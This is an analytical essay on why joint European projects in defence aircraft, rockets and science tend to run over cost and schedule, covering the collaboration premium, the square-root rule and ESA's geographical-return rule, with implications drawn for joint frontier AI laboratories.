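# Why pooled sovereignty fails, and what that predicts for joint frontier AI projects

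## What pooled sovereignty means and which joint projects test it

Under pooled sovereignty, several states make decisions jointly and must all carry them out, including the states that voted against them. The European Union is the best-known example. Its members decide trade and farming policy jointly, and most share a currency. Over the past seventy years, European governments have also tried to build expensive things together, including an army, combat aircraft, rockets and a physics laboratory. Airbus, which grew out of one of these efforts, now shares the world market for large airliners with Boeing. Other projects arrived years late, and a fighter planned by France, Germany and Spain collapsed in 2026. Some Europeans blame shared control for these delays and failures, while others think governments shared too little of it. The disagreement has become more pressing now that several of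 the same governments want to build advanced artificial intelligence together.

### Pooling, delegation and cooperation

States can act together without pooling sovereignty, and they can give up control by pooling or by delegating. In *Delegation and pooling in international organizations*, Hooghe and Marks (2014) define pooling as joint decision-making among the member states themselves. The extent of pooling depends on the voting rule, whether each state must ratify a decision afterwards, and whether the decision is binding. They define delegation as a conditional grant of authority to an independent body, such as a permanent secretariat or a court.

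The Council of the European Union, where national ministers vote on laws, is an example of pooling. It passes most laws by qualified majority, which requires 55 per cent of the states, representing 65 per cent of the population. In March 2023 the Council adopted a rule that new cars sold from 2035 must emit no carbon dioxide. Poland voted against the rule but was still bound by it. The European Central Bank is an example of delegation. It sets one interest rate for every country that uses the euro, and finance ministers have no vote on it.

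Intergovernmental cooperation leaves each state free to refuse or leave. The University of Portsmouth's *Sovereignty intergovernmentalism and supranationalism* (2013), a set of teaching notes, describes the veto as the usual safeguard, since a state that can block any proposal has given up none of its sovereignty. For example, the EU can impose sanctions on a foreign country only if every member government agrees.

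Andrew Moravcsik (2018), in *Preferences, Power and Institutions in 21st-century Europe*, argues that states pool and delegate sovereignty mainly when each of them will later be tempted to block or dodge what it has agreed. Giving up the veto and accepting a binding vote or an independent court makes the promise believable. Robert Keohane (1995), in *Hobbes's dilemma and institutional change in world politics*, describes sovereignty under these conditions as something to bargain with, since a state can trade some of its legal authority for influence over what its neighbours do. Keohane noted that even in the European Community, the EU's forerunner, each member kept a veto over changes to the founding treaty and nobody would use force to stop a member from leaving.

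The literature uses these terms more loosely than this suggests. Jupille and Parsons (2022), in *Was Anybody Ever a Liberal Intergovernmentalist?*, complain that Moravcsik never clearly defines pooling beyond saying that it involves deciding future matters by qualified majority. The distinction between pooling and delegation still matters because the two carry different risks. A state that delegates may find the independent body pursuing its own agenda, whereas a state that pools may lose a vote on something it cares about. Pooling and delegation were almost uncorrelated (0.02) across the 72 international organisations that Hooghe and Marks scored for 2010. NATO, for example, scored 0.28 on delegation and zero on pooling.

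Governments also outvote each other less often than formal rules suggest. Moravcsik points out that ministers in the Council seldom use qualified majority voting, even where the treaties allow it. They look for a compromise or an opt-out that the reluctant government can accept, partly because each of them may be the reluctant one next time. A project with majority voting on paper may therefore run much like one with vetoes, so its decision rule is only a rough guide to who controls what.

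### Ten joint projects

Most of Europe's large joint projects sit nearer to the sanctions example than to the central bank.

| Project | Began | Members | Decision rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Defence Community | Treaty signed 1952 | Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, Netherlands, West Germany | Pooled and delegated: an independent executive, plus a council voting by majority on some matters and unanimously on others | Never began; the French parliament blocked ratification in 1954 |
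| CERN (particle physics) | 1954 | 12 European states at first, now more than 20 | Partly pooled: one vote per state, mostly by majority; permanent staff | Operating; its experiments found the Higgs boson in 2012 |
| European Space Agency (ESA) | 1975 | 10 European states at first, now more than 20 | Partly pooled: one vote per state, but unanimity on the size of the common budget; states choose which optional programmes to join | Operating; its Ariane 6 rocket first flew in 2024, four years late |
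| Tornado (combat aircraft) | 1969 | Italy, UK, West Germany | Intergovernmental: partners must agree | In service from about 1980; nearly 1,000 built |
| Eurofighter (combat aircraft) | 1983 | Germany, Italy, Spain, UK; France left in 1985 | Intergovernmental: partners must agree | In service since 2003, late and over cost |
| A400M (military transport aircraft) | Contract signed 2003 | Belgium, France, Germany, Luxembourg, Spain, Turkey, UK | Intergovernmental, through a joint procurement agency | In service since 2013, about four years late and over cost |
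| Future Combat Air System (FCAS) | 2017 | France, Germany; Spain from 2019 | Intergovernmental: partners must agree | Joint fighter cancelled in 2026 |
| Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP) | 2022 | Italy, Japan, UK | Intergovernmental, through a joint treaty organisation | In development; first aircraft due in 2035 |
| Airbus (airliners) | 1970 | Firms from France and Germany, later Spain and the UK | Control by companies: a consortium, then a single company from 2001 | One of the two dominant makers of large airliners |
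| MBDA (missiles) | 2001 | Firms from France, Italy and the UK; a German firm from 2006 | Control by one company with several shareholders | Europe's largest missile maker |

Only the Defence Community would have put weapons and soldiers under deeply pooled control, and it never started. ALCIDE Project's *The European Defense Community (EDC)* describes a plan to put national units in a common uniform, group them into multinational army corps and place them under "supranational echelons". France would still have kept separate forces for Indochina and its African territories. The treaty's defeat is good evidence that states balk at pooling their armies, but it is no evidence of how well a pooled army would have bought weapons.

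CERN and ESA are harder to classify. Nicolas Rüffin's *Who (or What) Makes International Science Policymaking Successful?* calls both intergovernmental research organisations, and governments founded and still fund them. But each has a permanent staff and makes many of its decisions by majority vote. Airbus and MBDA are closer to delegation than to pooling, because companies made the design decisions for airliners and missiles without a joint vote by their home governments. Governments did finance some of the work, buy many of the missiles and, in the case of Airbus, hold shares.

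The work of Hooghe and Marks helps to explain why the combat aircraft cluster where they do. Organisations with many members have a strong reason to relax the veto, since each extra veto makes deadlock likelier. That reason is much weaker for a fighter programme with three or four partners. Hooghe and Marks also find that states resist pooling most in organisations with a broad remit, because broad remits reach further into domestic politics. This fits less well, since building one aircraft is about as narrow as a remit can be. The misfit is probably because a fighter affects jobs, exports and, in France, the nuclear deterrent, so losing a vote on it would hurt a government at home.

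### What counts as failure

Cancellation is the most obvious kind of failure, but it isn't always the worst, because a project that its members can stop early may waste less than one they can't. *Building weapons together (or not)* (Andersson, 2023), a brief for the EU's security think tank, recalls a common criticism of the American F-35, that the programme grew too large and too expensive and nobody could cancel it because no competitor remained.

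Projects that survive can be judged on cost, schedule and performance, the Pentagon's usual measures. Each can be compared with the project's own plan or with what one country would have managed alone, and the two comparisons often lead to different conclusions. The A400M was late and over budget, but it gave seven countries an aircraft that most of them would never have built alone.

Cost tables leave out autonomy. By Andersson's count in 2023, ten European countries had chosen the F-35, and some 500 could eventually fly over Europe. Buyers get a proven aircraft and the economies of scale from a production run of about 2,400 for the American forces alone, but they depend on an American company and the American government for a central part of their defence. A joint European fighter might well cost more per aircraft and still be the better choice for a government that wants to avoid this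 dependence. But a joint fighter also limits autonomy, because each partner depends on the others. France kept national control by leaving the Eurofighter project and building the Rafale by itself, but Europe ended up with two fighters where it might have had one.

How any of the ten projects is judged therefore depends on the measure. The Eurofighter did badly on cost and schedule but well on autonomy from the United States. GCAP can so far be judged only on whether it has survived.

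### Too much joint control, or too little pooling

One explanation for the poor results is joint control by states. Each government has its own requirements, firms and timetable, and the design has to satisfy all of them. Andersson provides evidence for this view, though he does not make the general claim. France has wanted multirole aircraft that can fly from a carrier and sell abroad, while Britain and Germany have traditionally wanted heavy long-range interceptors. Sweden wants agile fighters that can operate from short stretches of road with a small ground crew. For tanks, France prefers lighter vehicles for operations overseas, while Germany prefers heavy armour for a war in central Europe.

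Voting would not remove these differences. If the other partners had outvoted France on carrier operations, France would have owned a share in an aircraft that its navy could not use. Andersson also doubts that a single European programme is the right goal. He attributes the Leopard 2 tank's adoption by 14 European armies to four decades of competition against rival designs.

The opposing explanation is that most of these projects pooled little sovereignty. Governments described the projects as integration but kept their vetoes and protected their own firms. Theodoros Tsikas makes this argument about the cancelled fighter in European Interest's *The FCAS failure and the case for a European Defence Union*. The official reasons were quarrels between Dassault and Airbus over the division of work, intellectual property and access to sensitive technology. Tsikas thinks the deeper trouble was that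 the governments had different strategic aims and could not impose a compromise on their companies. He wants more central authority over buying major weapons, with the most capable firm leading the industrial work. He also wants a common European force, which is his best answer to clashing requirements because one army would need only one kind of tank.

Tsikas and Andersson also disagree about how bad the present fragmentation is. Tsikas cites around 130 major weapons systems in use across the EU's 27 members, compared with roughly 30 in the United States. Andersson had already objected that such counts include everything armies have accumulated over decades. He counted only the models still in production in 2023 and found three fighter types in the EU and four in the United States, and one main battle tank in each. His figures somewhat weaken the case for merging programmes, though the old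 equipment still needs separate spare parts and training.

If shared control causes joint projects to fail, those in which partners gave up more of their national say should do no better than the rest, and probably worse. They should do better if the cause is too little pooling. The ten cases can only partly settle which explanation is right, because none is a weapons programme that states ran under binding majority votes. The most successful, Airbus and MBDA, gave control to a company, which suggests that delegation may matter more than voting rules. CERN's members also had an easier task, since the Higgs boson has no commercial or military use, and states may simply pool where there is least to fight over. Almost any failure short of a federal state can be blamed on insufficient integration, so that explanation is only meaningful if it identifies in advance which projects should go well.

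### Why frontier AI has joined the list

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Training one takes enormous computing capacity (compute), scarce researchers and a lot of money. American companies lead, followed by Chinese companies. Most other countries rent access to models that run on foreign servers under foreign laws. For middle powers, meaning wealthy and technically advanced states other than the United States and China, this looks a lot like the fighter problem. The product matters for security and the economy, most of them cannot afford to develop it alone, and buying it abroad leaves them dependent.

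The Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) announced on 2 December that seven European states would combine public computing capacity with private investment in a joint laboratory. The aim is to rely less on American and Chinese providers, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

The same measures of failure apply to joint AI projects, but delay matters more. A fighter jet that arrives five years late can still serve for thirty, whereas a model that reaches the 2027 standard in 2029 is no longer a frontier model, so a slow project fails to meet its goal. It might still provide some autonomy, because anyone with a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, can run it without a foreign supplier's permission. A government might reasonably pay for that even if the model were second-best.

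## How sharing a development bill also makes it bigger

### Why governments share the bill

A government pays to design and test a fighter once, whether it then buys fifty or five hundred. *Magnitude of the Cost Structure of Defence Research and Development Programmes* (2018), written for the European Commission by outside researchers, puts this fixed cost at €12 billion to €15 billion for a European combat aircraft, or 25 to 30 per cent of the programme's total cost. A country that bought 150 aircraft would spend €80 million to €100 million on development for each one, on top of the cost of building it. If four countries each bought 150 aircraft of a shared design and the development bill stayed the same, the development cost per aircraft would fall to between €20 million and €25 million.

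Longer production runs bring a second saving, because workers get faster as they repeat a job. Matthews and Al-Saadi (2021) report in *Organisational Complexity of the Eurofighter Typhoon Collaborative Supply Chain* that the hours needed to build an aircraft typically fall by 20 per cent each time total output doubles. Keith Hartley, a defence economist at the University of York, applies this idea to Europe's fighters in the Economics Observatory's *Global defence spending*. By October 2025 customers had ordered 782 Eurofighters, 710 French Rafales and 369 Swedish Gripens. He estimates that building one type instead of three would have cut production costs by 10 to 20 per cent.

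Michael Heseltine, Britain's defence secretary in the mid-1980s, made the same case for joining the Eurofighter. A history published by the RAF quotes his forecast that the five countries then involved would want 800 to 1,000 aircraft and might export nearly as many. He also argued that developing a fighter nationally would cost 15 to 20 per cent more. France then left, and by 2021 the other four had ordered 511 aircraft for themselves and sold 151 abroad.

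Lorell and Lowell (1995), in the RAND study *Pros and Cons of International Weapons Procurement Collaboration*, argue that European governments mostly wanted joint projects to keep a full range of arms industries at home and to bind their allies closer. Saving money was not always the main aim, and French officials admitted that they had made no detailed cost studies before or after most of their early joint projects.

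### Where the extra money goes

A joint project usually costs more in total and takes longer than the same project run by one country. This difference is the collaboration premium.

Some of the premium pays for negotiation. Matthews and Al-Saadi report that in one year the Eurofighter's partner companies planned 585 meetings and held 796. Government committees could draw up to 60 people, and contracts could take two years to settle before development work began. The premium also pays for extra buildings and equipment, since each partner wants its own flight-test centre and final assembly line, and the partners divide the work by country rather than by cost.

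*Maximising the benefits of defence equipment co-operation* (2001), a report by Britain's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, includes an estimate of how this affects production. The office's consultants thought that doubling output could cut the cost of each weapon by up to 10 per cent, but that joint projects achieve only about half the usual economies of scale. The loss isn't inevitable. When the United States and a group of four European countries set up separate production lines for the same rocket launcher, their unit costs were similar at first. The American line then sold more than 200 launchers to 11 other countries, while the European line sold none outside the group.

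National variants add to the cost. Britain and France built the Jaguar attack aircraft together in the 1960s, sharing the airframe and engines but fitting their own electronics. France had wanted a cheap trainer and got a more capable and expensive aircraft, so it then started a joint project with Germany to get the trainer. The differences also grow after delivery. Only 30 per cent of modifications to the Tornado were common to its three partners. The partners in the Eurofighter, which the RAF calls the Typhoon, buy spares and repairs jointly, but the National Audit Office's *Management of the Typhoon Project* (2011) describes separate national support contracts as well.

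Partners can also change their minds. In 1993 Germany cut its order for a jointly developed battlefield radar from 28 systems to five. This raised the production cost of each radar by 25 per cent, and the partners needed 42 months to agree on a cheaper programme.

### The square-root rule

Defence economists often estimate the premium with two formulas, which Matthews and Al-Saadi trace to a 1976 publication by Delpeche, a French official. A joint project's total development cost equals that of a national project multiplied by the square root of the number of partners, and its development time equals the national time multiplied by the cube root of that number.

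Suppose one country could develop an aircraft for €40 billion in ten years. With four partners, the square root of four is two, so the project costs €80 billion. Each partner pays €20 billion if they split the bill equally. The cube root of four is about 1.59, so the work takes about sixteen years. The same sums for other numbers of partners give:

| Partners | Total development cost | Each partner's equal share | Time |
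|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €40 billion | €40 billion | 10 years |
| 2 | €57 billion | €28 billion | 12.6 years |
| 3 | €69 billion | €23 billion | 14.4 years |
| 4 | €80 billion | €20 billion | 15.9 years |
| 7 | €106 billion | €15 billion | 19.1 years |

Under this rule, each extra partner lowers everyone's share, but by less each time. The second partner saves the first almost €12 billion. A seventh saves each of the other six about €1.2 billion and adds roughly a year to the schedule. A government in a hurry would therefore want few partners, even if more would save it money.

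Whether €80 billion is a waste depends on what the four countries would have done otherwise. Four national aircraft would have cost them €160 billion to develop, so the joint project halves their combined spending. But if three of them would have bought an American fighter, each of those three is paying €20 billion for development it could mostly have avoided.

Lorell and Lowell give a harsher version of the rule, in which the cost of each finished weapon, rather than the cost of developing it, rises with the square root of the number of partners. Four partners would then pay double for each aircraft and save nothing. They say the rule has "no basis in empirical analysis", although the Pentagon's inspector general used it in 1992 to estimate the savings from joint projects. Matthews and Al-Saadi say that nobody has validated Delpeche's formulas.

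### Testing the rule

In a 2001 report, the National Audit Office identified five British programmes for which officials had estimated the cost of both joint and national development.

| Programme | Partners | Joint cost as % of national cost, estimated | Square-root rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurofighter | 4 | 196 | 200 |
| Common New Generation Frigate | 3 | 179 | 173 |
| Tornado | 3 | 161 | 173 |
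| Merlin helicopter | 2 | 143 | 141 |
| TRACER armoured vehicle | 2 | 141 | 141 |

The figures fit the rule almost too well. They are forecasts from when the government approved each programme, and the auditors warned that nobody could check the estimates for national options that Britain never built. The TRACER figure matches the rule exactly, so officials may have used the rule to produce it. If the Eurofighter estimate was right, Britain's 33 per cent share of the development bill came to about 65 per cent of the cost of going alone, which is a smaller saving than the formula gives with an equal split.

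The auditors also asked project managers why their programmes had gone over budget. The managers blamed co-operation for £145 million of a £1.3 billion net overrun on joint development, or about 11 per cent. (The report gives 2 per cent, which does not match its own figures.) This does not rule out a large premium, because an overrun is growth beyond the original estimate, and these estimates already included the premium. The 36 joint programmes in the survey had also slipped by an average of 28 months, and managers blamed co-operation for 11 of those months, a much larger share than for the overrun. Waiting for partners to approve the next phase or find the money for it had delayed seven programmes by a combined 110 months.

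Hartley and Braddon (2014), in *Collaborative projects and the number of partner nations*, ran a regression on a limited sample of projects and compared Airbus with Boeing. They found no evidence that having more partners lengthens development. This is only weak evidence against the cube-root formula, because the formula makes a four-nation project just 26 per cent longer than a two-nation one, and a small sample could easily miss that difference. Airbus is also an odd test, since companies rather than governments ran its projects. The study measured efficiency by development time, so it leaves the cost formula largely untested.

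In earlier work that Lorell and Lowell summarise, RAND researchers scored six European joint aircraft on how extensively the partners collaborated. The projects with more extensive collaboration lasted longer, but they did not slip much further behind schedule than national projects. This is compatible with Hartley and Braddon's result, because the number of partners does not determine how extensively they collaborate.

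Evidence on actual costs is scarcer, partly because partners often don't know what the others have spent. Lorell and Lowell compared French military aircraft projects between 1965 and 1970. The national ones ranged from 3 per cent under budget to 33 per cent over. Three of the four joint ones had similar or slightly worse overruns, of 17 to 37 per cent. The fourth, the Jaguar, went 309 per cent over. It appears to have cost each partner much more than France spent on the Mirage F-1, a national fighter that was arguably more complex. Under the square-root rule, each of two partners pays 71 per cent of the cost of a national project, so the Jaguar's premium was far larger than the rule predicts. But this is one extreme case, and the initial French estimates may have been unrealistic.

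The F-16 did much better. Five countries produced it together from the 1970s, and the US Air Force paid only about 5 per cent more for its first 650 aircraft than it would have paid without the partners. An American firm had already designed the aircraft and the United States largely ran the programme, so the partners shared production but very little of the design. This suggests that much of the premium comes from designing together, though the F-16 can't refute a rule about joint development.

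The European Commission's study similarly attributes especially high overruns on joint programmes to the lack of integrated public management or a single prime contractor, the firm that answers for the whole product. It cites the Eurofighter and the NH90 helicopter. Two examples are too few to test this explanation, but if it is right, the number of partners is a poor predictor of cost, and governments could share a project cheaply by agreeing to put somebody in charge.

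### Rafale against Eurofighter

France left the Eurofighter project in 1985 and built a similar aircraft, the Rafale, alone, which allows a rough comparison. The remaining partners agreed on development that year, flew the Eurofighter in 1994 and had it in service in 2003, eighteen years after the agreement. France flew a Rafale demonstrator in 1986, its navy began receiving the aircraft around 2001, and its air force had an operational squadron in 2006. If the French navy's sixteen years is the time one country needs, the cube-root formula gives about 25 years for four partners, seven more than they took. The comparison is imperfect because governments slowed both programmes when the Cold War ended and budgets fell.

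The Independent's *Eurofighter crash-lands in audit* reported a British finding that the aircraft's development was three years behind schedule and £662 million, or 23 per cent, over budget. The RAF would have to spend another £104 million to keep older aircraft flying. A paper by Davies for the US Air Force's Air University cites a British defence think tank's estimate that the delay could have cost up to £4.5 billion in lost military value. The Eurofighter would become obsolete on the same date however late it arrived, so each year of delay shortened its useful life by a year.

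The square-root rule implies that the Eurofighter, with four partners, cost twice as much to develop as the Rafale. The partners ordered 511 aircraft for themselves, 1.8 times the 286 planned for France. Under the rule, they would therefore have paid about 12 per cent more in development costs per aircraft than France did, despite their larger order. Matthews and Al-Saadi, writing in 2021, nevertheless thought the Rafale was probably the more expensive aircraft, but said the answer depends heavily on sales. Exports have since brought the Rafale's orders close to the Eurofighter's.

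France paid the full development cost of its own aircraft, while Britain paid about a third of a larger bill. Sharing development reduces what each government spends more reliably than it reduces the cost of an aircraft.

France also had an unusually good manufacturer. According to Ataman's *Europe's next-gen fighter jet is dead*, RAND was already studying Dassault in the 1970s to learn how it delivered advanced fighters on time and at well below American costs. Michel Yakovleff, a retired French general, gives some of the credit to the French air force, which writes fairly general requirements and lets Dassault settle the technical compromises. The Rafale is therefore a demanding standard for a joint project, and a country without a manufacturer as good as Dassault could not expect to match it alone.

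### National projects overrun too

Davies also examined the British defence ministry's largest projects from 1999 to 2013. Of 31 national projects, 15 cost more than their original approval. Across the group, costs grew by 5 per cent and projects ran 22 months late on average. The worst overruns were on the Queen Elizabeth aircraft carriers and the first Astute submarines, which both went more than 50 per cent over.

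The 22 projects that Davies classed as collaborative look better partly because they include finished equipment that Britain bought from abroad, such as American transport aircraft, which tended to arrive on time and on budget. On average, the 22 projects came in 5 per cent under budget and 17 months late. Only five went over budget, and all five were joint developments. The A400M and the Merlin helicopter each went more than 30 per cent over.

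Like the auditors' overruns, these figures leave out any premium already in the approved budget. The two groups also contain different equipment, since aircraft made up 94 per cent of British collaborative spending in the period and almost all the warships were national. Still, an overrun of 20 or 30 per cent on a joint project is weak evidence against joint projects, since national ones often overrun by as much.

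Britain left the joint frigate programme with France and Italy in 1999, citing unacceptable costs and the companies' failure to agree on a prime contractor. It then built the Type 45 itself to replace its old destroyers. The first ship was due in November 2007 but entered service in July 2010. Costs had risen so much by 2004 that the government cut the planned fleet from twelve ships to six.

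## Work in proportion to payments at the European Space Agency

Dividing work by country is one reason joint projects cost more. The European Space Agency (ESA), which develops Europe's main rockets and many of its satellites, gives each member country's firms contracts in proportion to what their government pays in. Officials call this rule geographical return or *juste retour*. Partners in combat aircraft projects usually divide work according to how many aircraft each country orders, and CERN follows a looser rule for its purchases.

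### From subscription to contract

Every ESA member must contribute to the agency's mandatory activities, mainly space science, according to the size of its economy. Members choose whether to join the optional programmes, which include rockets, Earth observation and telecommunications. ESA tells prospective suppliers that optional programmes bring in about 80 per cent of its members' contributions.

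ESA proposes a budget for each optional programme. Ministers meet about every three years and announce how much their countries will subscribe, and the total may be less than ESA proposed. According to ESA's *Subscription to optional programmes at the CM25* (2025), the agency asked for €1,024 million at the November 2025 meeting to support flights of its Ariane 6 rocket. France subscribed €537 million, Germany €159 million and Ireland €2 million.

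Each subscription gives a country a claim on contracts, which ESA tracks with a return coefficient. JAXA's *Annex V*, a copy of the relevant part of ESA's founding treaty on the Japanese space agency's website, contains the formula:

return coefficient = country's share of the value of all contracts ÷ country's share of all contributions

A coefficient of 1 means exact balance. Both sets of shares add up to 100 per cent, so one country can rise above 1 only if another falls below it.

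ESA adjusts the value of contracts for their technological interest before it works out the shares. Suppose two countries each pay half of a programme and each win €100 million of work. The first country's firms build instruments, which count in full, and the second's construct buildings, which count for half. (These weights are invented.) The weighted total is €150 million, so the first country has a coefficient of 1.33 and the second 0.67. ESA would owe the second country more work even though its firms had received the same amount of money.

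Suppose a country pays 20 per cent of a €1 billion programme, and ESA spends the whole sum on contracts of equal weight. If the country's firms win 17 per cent of the contracts by value, its coefficient is 17 divided by 20, or 0.85. Its firms have €170 million of work and would have €200 million at exact balance, so reaching balance would mean moving €30 million of work to them from firms in other countries.

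ESA can make this correction more easily with contracts it has yet to place, but the longer it waits, the more the correction distorts competition. If the country had won 17 per cent of the first €900 million, its firms would need €47 million of the last €100 million, however good their bids were.

ESA guarantees a minimum rather than exact balance. Under the treaty, this minimum may never fall below 0.8, and members have since set stricter targets. *Industrial policy and geographical distribution* gives 0.98 as an example. In the case above, €26 million would have to move if the minimum were 0.98, and nothing would have to move if it were 0.8.

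Officials compute the coefficients every quarter and review them formally every three years. When a country's coefficient falls below the minimum, the director general must propose ways to correct the shortfall within a year under the normal purchasing rules. If these don't work, the director general must propose measures that put the country's return ahead of those rules.

Most of the adjustment happens earlier, when companies bid. ESA can restrict a tender to firms from particular countries, and companies assemble their teams to match countries' subscriptions. ESA also audits firms to check where they do the work, since a company could otherwise open a small office in a country that was owed contracts and do the work elsewhere.

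ESA sets a minimum for each programme as well as overall, and a surplus in one programme cannot make up for a deficit in another. The agency therefore has to find Irish firms roughly €2 million of work on Ariane 6 support, even if they have won plenty of satellite contracts.

European Spaceflight's *ESA Director General Reaffirms Geo-Return Policy as "Fundamental"* puts the actual return at between 0.9 and 0.95 for all members over five years. This may be the ratio of contracts to the cash that governments pay, some of which covers ESA's own costs. It can't be the treaty's coefficient, because that cannot be below 1 for every member.

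### Europa, Ariane and Ariane 6

The governments behind Europa, Europe's first joint rocket, divided the work by nation and put no one in charge of the whole. Six European countries and Australia set up the European Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO) in the early 1960s to build it. Britain made the first stage from a missile it had cancelled, France made the second, West Germany made the third, and Italy supplied the test satellite. Each government hired its own firms, and ELDO's small staff had little power to overrule them. The British stage generally worked, but all four attempts to reach orbit between 1968 and 1971 failed, and the governments abandoned the rocket in 1973.

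France then proposed Ariane and offered to pay more than 60 per cent of the development cost and to cover any large overrun. In return, the French space agency managed the programme and a French company, Aérospatiale, led the industrial work. Ariane reached orbit on its first flight, in December 1979, and by the 1990s it was carrying around half of the world's commercial satellites.

The other countries that paid for Ariane also got contracts in proportion, so dividing work by nation cannot by itself explain why Europa failed. The French agency could settle technical disputes, and that was probably the more important difference. This fits the F-16, which several countries built together cheaply under American leadership. But France had also been launching its own small rocket since 1965, and its engineers could learn from Europa's mistakes.

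France's large payment also helped because it covered most of the bill, so France could keep most of the work without breaking the rule. If five countries each paid a fifth, the same rule would split a project into much smaller shares.

Ariane 6 had some of the same advantages but did worse. France still pays the most, and the Franco-German company ArianeGroup is the prime contractor. ArianeGroup assembles the main stage near Paris and the upper stage in Bremen, while firms in Italy, Switzerland and several other countries make large parts. A ship carries the stages to the launch site in South America. The rocket first flew in 2024, four years late.

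The delay brought new criticism of geographical return, which, as European Spaceflight notes, can complicate programmes, raise their costs and slow them down. It is hard to tell how much of the four-year delay came from the rule, because the pandemic and technical problems at the launch pad also held up the work. Japan's H3 rocket was also late, although Japan didn't have to share the work with other countries. Japan began developing it at about the same time and also planned a first flight in 2020, but the H3 first flew in 2023 and reached orbit only in 2024.

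Ariane 6 also needs a continuing subsidy. If the €1,024 million lasts until the next full ministerial meeting, in 2028, it comes to about €340 million a year, or €38 million per launch at nine launches a year. A good part of the subsidy is due to competition from the American company SpaceX, whose reusable rockets are much cheaper to fly. ESA's members chose a single-use design in 2014, a year before SpaceX first landed a booster after an orbital launch.

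Geographical return may have made that choice easier, because a reusable rocket needs fewer new boosters and so leaves less factory work to share among the countries that pay. The evidence for this is thin, since Japan also chose a single-use design. But the 2025 subscriptions suggest that governments care about existing factories. Governments subscribed almost all of the €1,024 million for flying Ariane 6, but only €146 million of the €304 million ESA wanted for new adaptations to the rocket.

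### Would governments pay without it?

Defenders of geographical return argue that governments contribute because of it. Eurospace's *Towards an evolution of the ESA Geographical Return* credits the rule with creating Europe's space industry and guaranteeing public money that would be hard to replace. Eurospace represents the companies that receive the contracts, so it has a stake in the rule. Walther Pelzer, the head of the German space agency, has also warned that scrapping the rule would weaken ESA and help those who want to disrupt European cooperation, according to the financial news site Eulerpool.

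At the November 2025 meeting, governments committed a record €22.3 billion for the next budget period, according to ESA (2025), 31 per cent more than in 2022, or 17 per cent more after inflation. The rise is weak evidence for the rule's defenders, because the rule applied in both years and so can't explain the difference.

ISS Tracker's *How Spain and Poland pushed Europes new priorities with record contributions* reports that Spain doubled its contribution to €1.87 billion and Poland raised its own from €198 million to €735 million. Britain was the only member to pay less, although it had improved its return. The *ESA Evaluation Synthesis Report*, published by the British government, credits the national space agency with helping British firms win more contracts.

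Security probably explains more of Poland's increase than contracts do. Poland was the largest subscriber to the first phase of a new Earth observation programme for security and crisis response, pledging €55 million of the €167 million total. ESA and Poland also agreed to study opening a new centre there for security work.

The defenders have better evidence in the programmes that governments choose to fund. Italy, whose company Avio builds the small Vega rocket, provided €139 million of the €161 million that members subscribed for a new Vega engine. Spain paid the entire €325 million for one group of satellites in the security programme. Governments prefer programmes that give work to their own firms, and a finance minister could hardly defend such sums if the contracts went abroad.

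This preference doesn't prove that governments would stop paying without a guarantee. The EU funds Galileo, its satellite navigation system, from a common budget to which every member state must contribute, and it doesn't promise any country a matching share of the contracts. Governments tolerate this partly because they can't withdraw their money from one programme. At ESA they can refuse any optional programme, so the guarantee matters more. Abolishing the guarantee might work only if governments gave up some of that freedom, which would mean pooling more sovereignty than they do now.

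### The Draghi report and ESA's response

Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, recommended abolishing geographical return in a September 2024 report for the EU. According to European Spaceflight's *EU Report Advocates for Scrapping ESA Geo-Return Policy*, Draghi wrote that the European space industry's sales were €8.3 billion in 2022, the lowest since 2009, and that the industry had failed to adapt to new launch technology. He blamed complex decision-making, geographical return and the lack of a preference for European suppliers. According to Eulerpool, he also argued that the rule duplicated capacity and steered money away from the most competitive firms.

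These causes are difficult to separate. *Building a European competitive edge in space* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CEPS, attributes slow purchasing to the overlapping responsibilities of the EU, ESA and national agencies, which would remain if the rule were abolished. Harvard's Belfer Center agrees with Draghi that the rule protects established national firms, and proposes a separate research consortium, modelled on Airbus, with €1 billion a year.

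ESA's members did not take Draghi's advice. In December 2024 the director general, Josef Aschbacher, said that they strongly supported the rule and that there was no question of dropping it. A review team from governments, industry and ESA suggested simpler changes. ESA would keep fewer separate balances and run broader programmes, so that it could more freely offset a shortfall in one area with work in another. Members were to vote on a revised policy in November 2025. ESA listed no change to the rule in its summary of that meeting or in its account of the October 2026 Council meeting (ESA 2026).

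Under geographical return, governments subscribe first and ESA then finds contracts for their firms. A bolder idea, "fair contribution", reverses this order. The prime contractor picks the best suppliers wherever they are, and governments then adjust their payments to match. If the contractor placed 40 per cent of the work in France, 35 per cent in Germany and 25 per cent in Italy, the three governments would pay in roughly those proportions.

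A government may refuse to pay for work that its firms have won, or may have set aside money for work that they have lost. ESA has kept a way to correct such mismatches. De Selding's *Placing new emphasis on competitiveness, ESA to relax GEO return rules* reports that prime contractors could choose their teams freely at first but might have to change their subcontractors later. If ESA often required such changes, it would in effect restore geographical return.

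### The European Launcher Challenge

ESA planned to try the new approach in the European Launcher Challenge, which supports private companies developing small rockets. An ESA director promised that geographical return would not constrain the companies' choice of partners. ESA selected five companies in July 2025, and in November governments decided how much to set aside for each. ESA signed the first three contracts in August 2026 (ESA, *First contracts kick off European Launcher Challenge*, 2026).

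| Company (rocket) | Home country | Subscriptions for its rocket | Share from home government | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isar Aerospace (Spectrum) | Germany | €205.7 million | 86% | €197.8 million |
| Rocket Factory Augsburg (RFA One) | Germany | €190.5 million | 95% | €186.9 million |
| MaiaSpace (Maia) | France | €184.2 million | 97% | Not signed by mid-November 2026 |
| PLD Space (Miura 5) | Spain | €169.1 million | Over 99% | €158.9 million |
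| Orbex (Prime) | UK | €34.9 million | 62% | None; no longer among the challengers |

France and Spain gave all their money to their own companies, and Germany gave 98 per cent to its two companies. The exceptions also mostly followed national interest. Norway backed Isar, which launches from a Norwegian site, and Britain gave €10 million to Rocket Factory Augsburg, which plans to launch from Scotland. Britain did not name a company for another €112 million.

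Governments therefore got their money back without a rule that required it. ESA's experts assessed each proposal, but each company that signed received at least 94 per cent of what governments had set aside for it. The companies were competing more for entry into the programme than for money, so the competition can't show whether governments would pay for a rocket that a foreign company had won the right to build.

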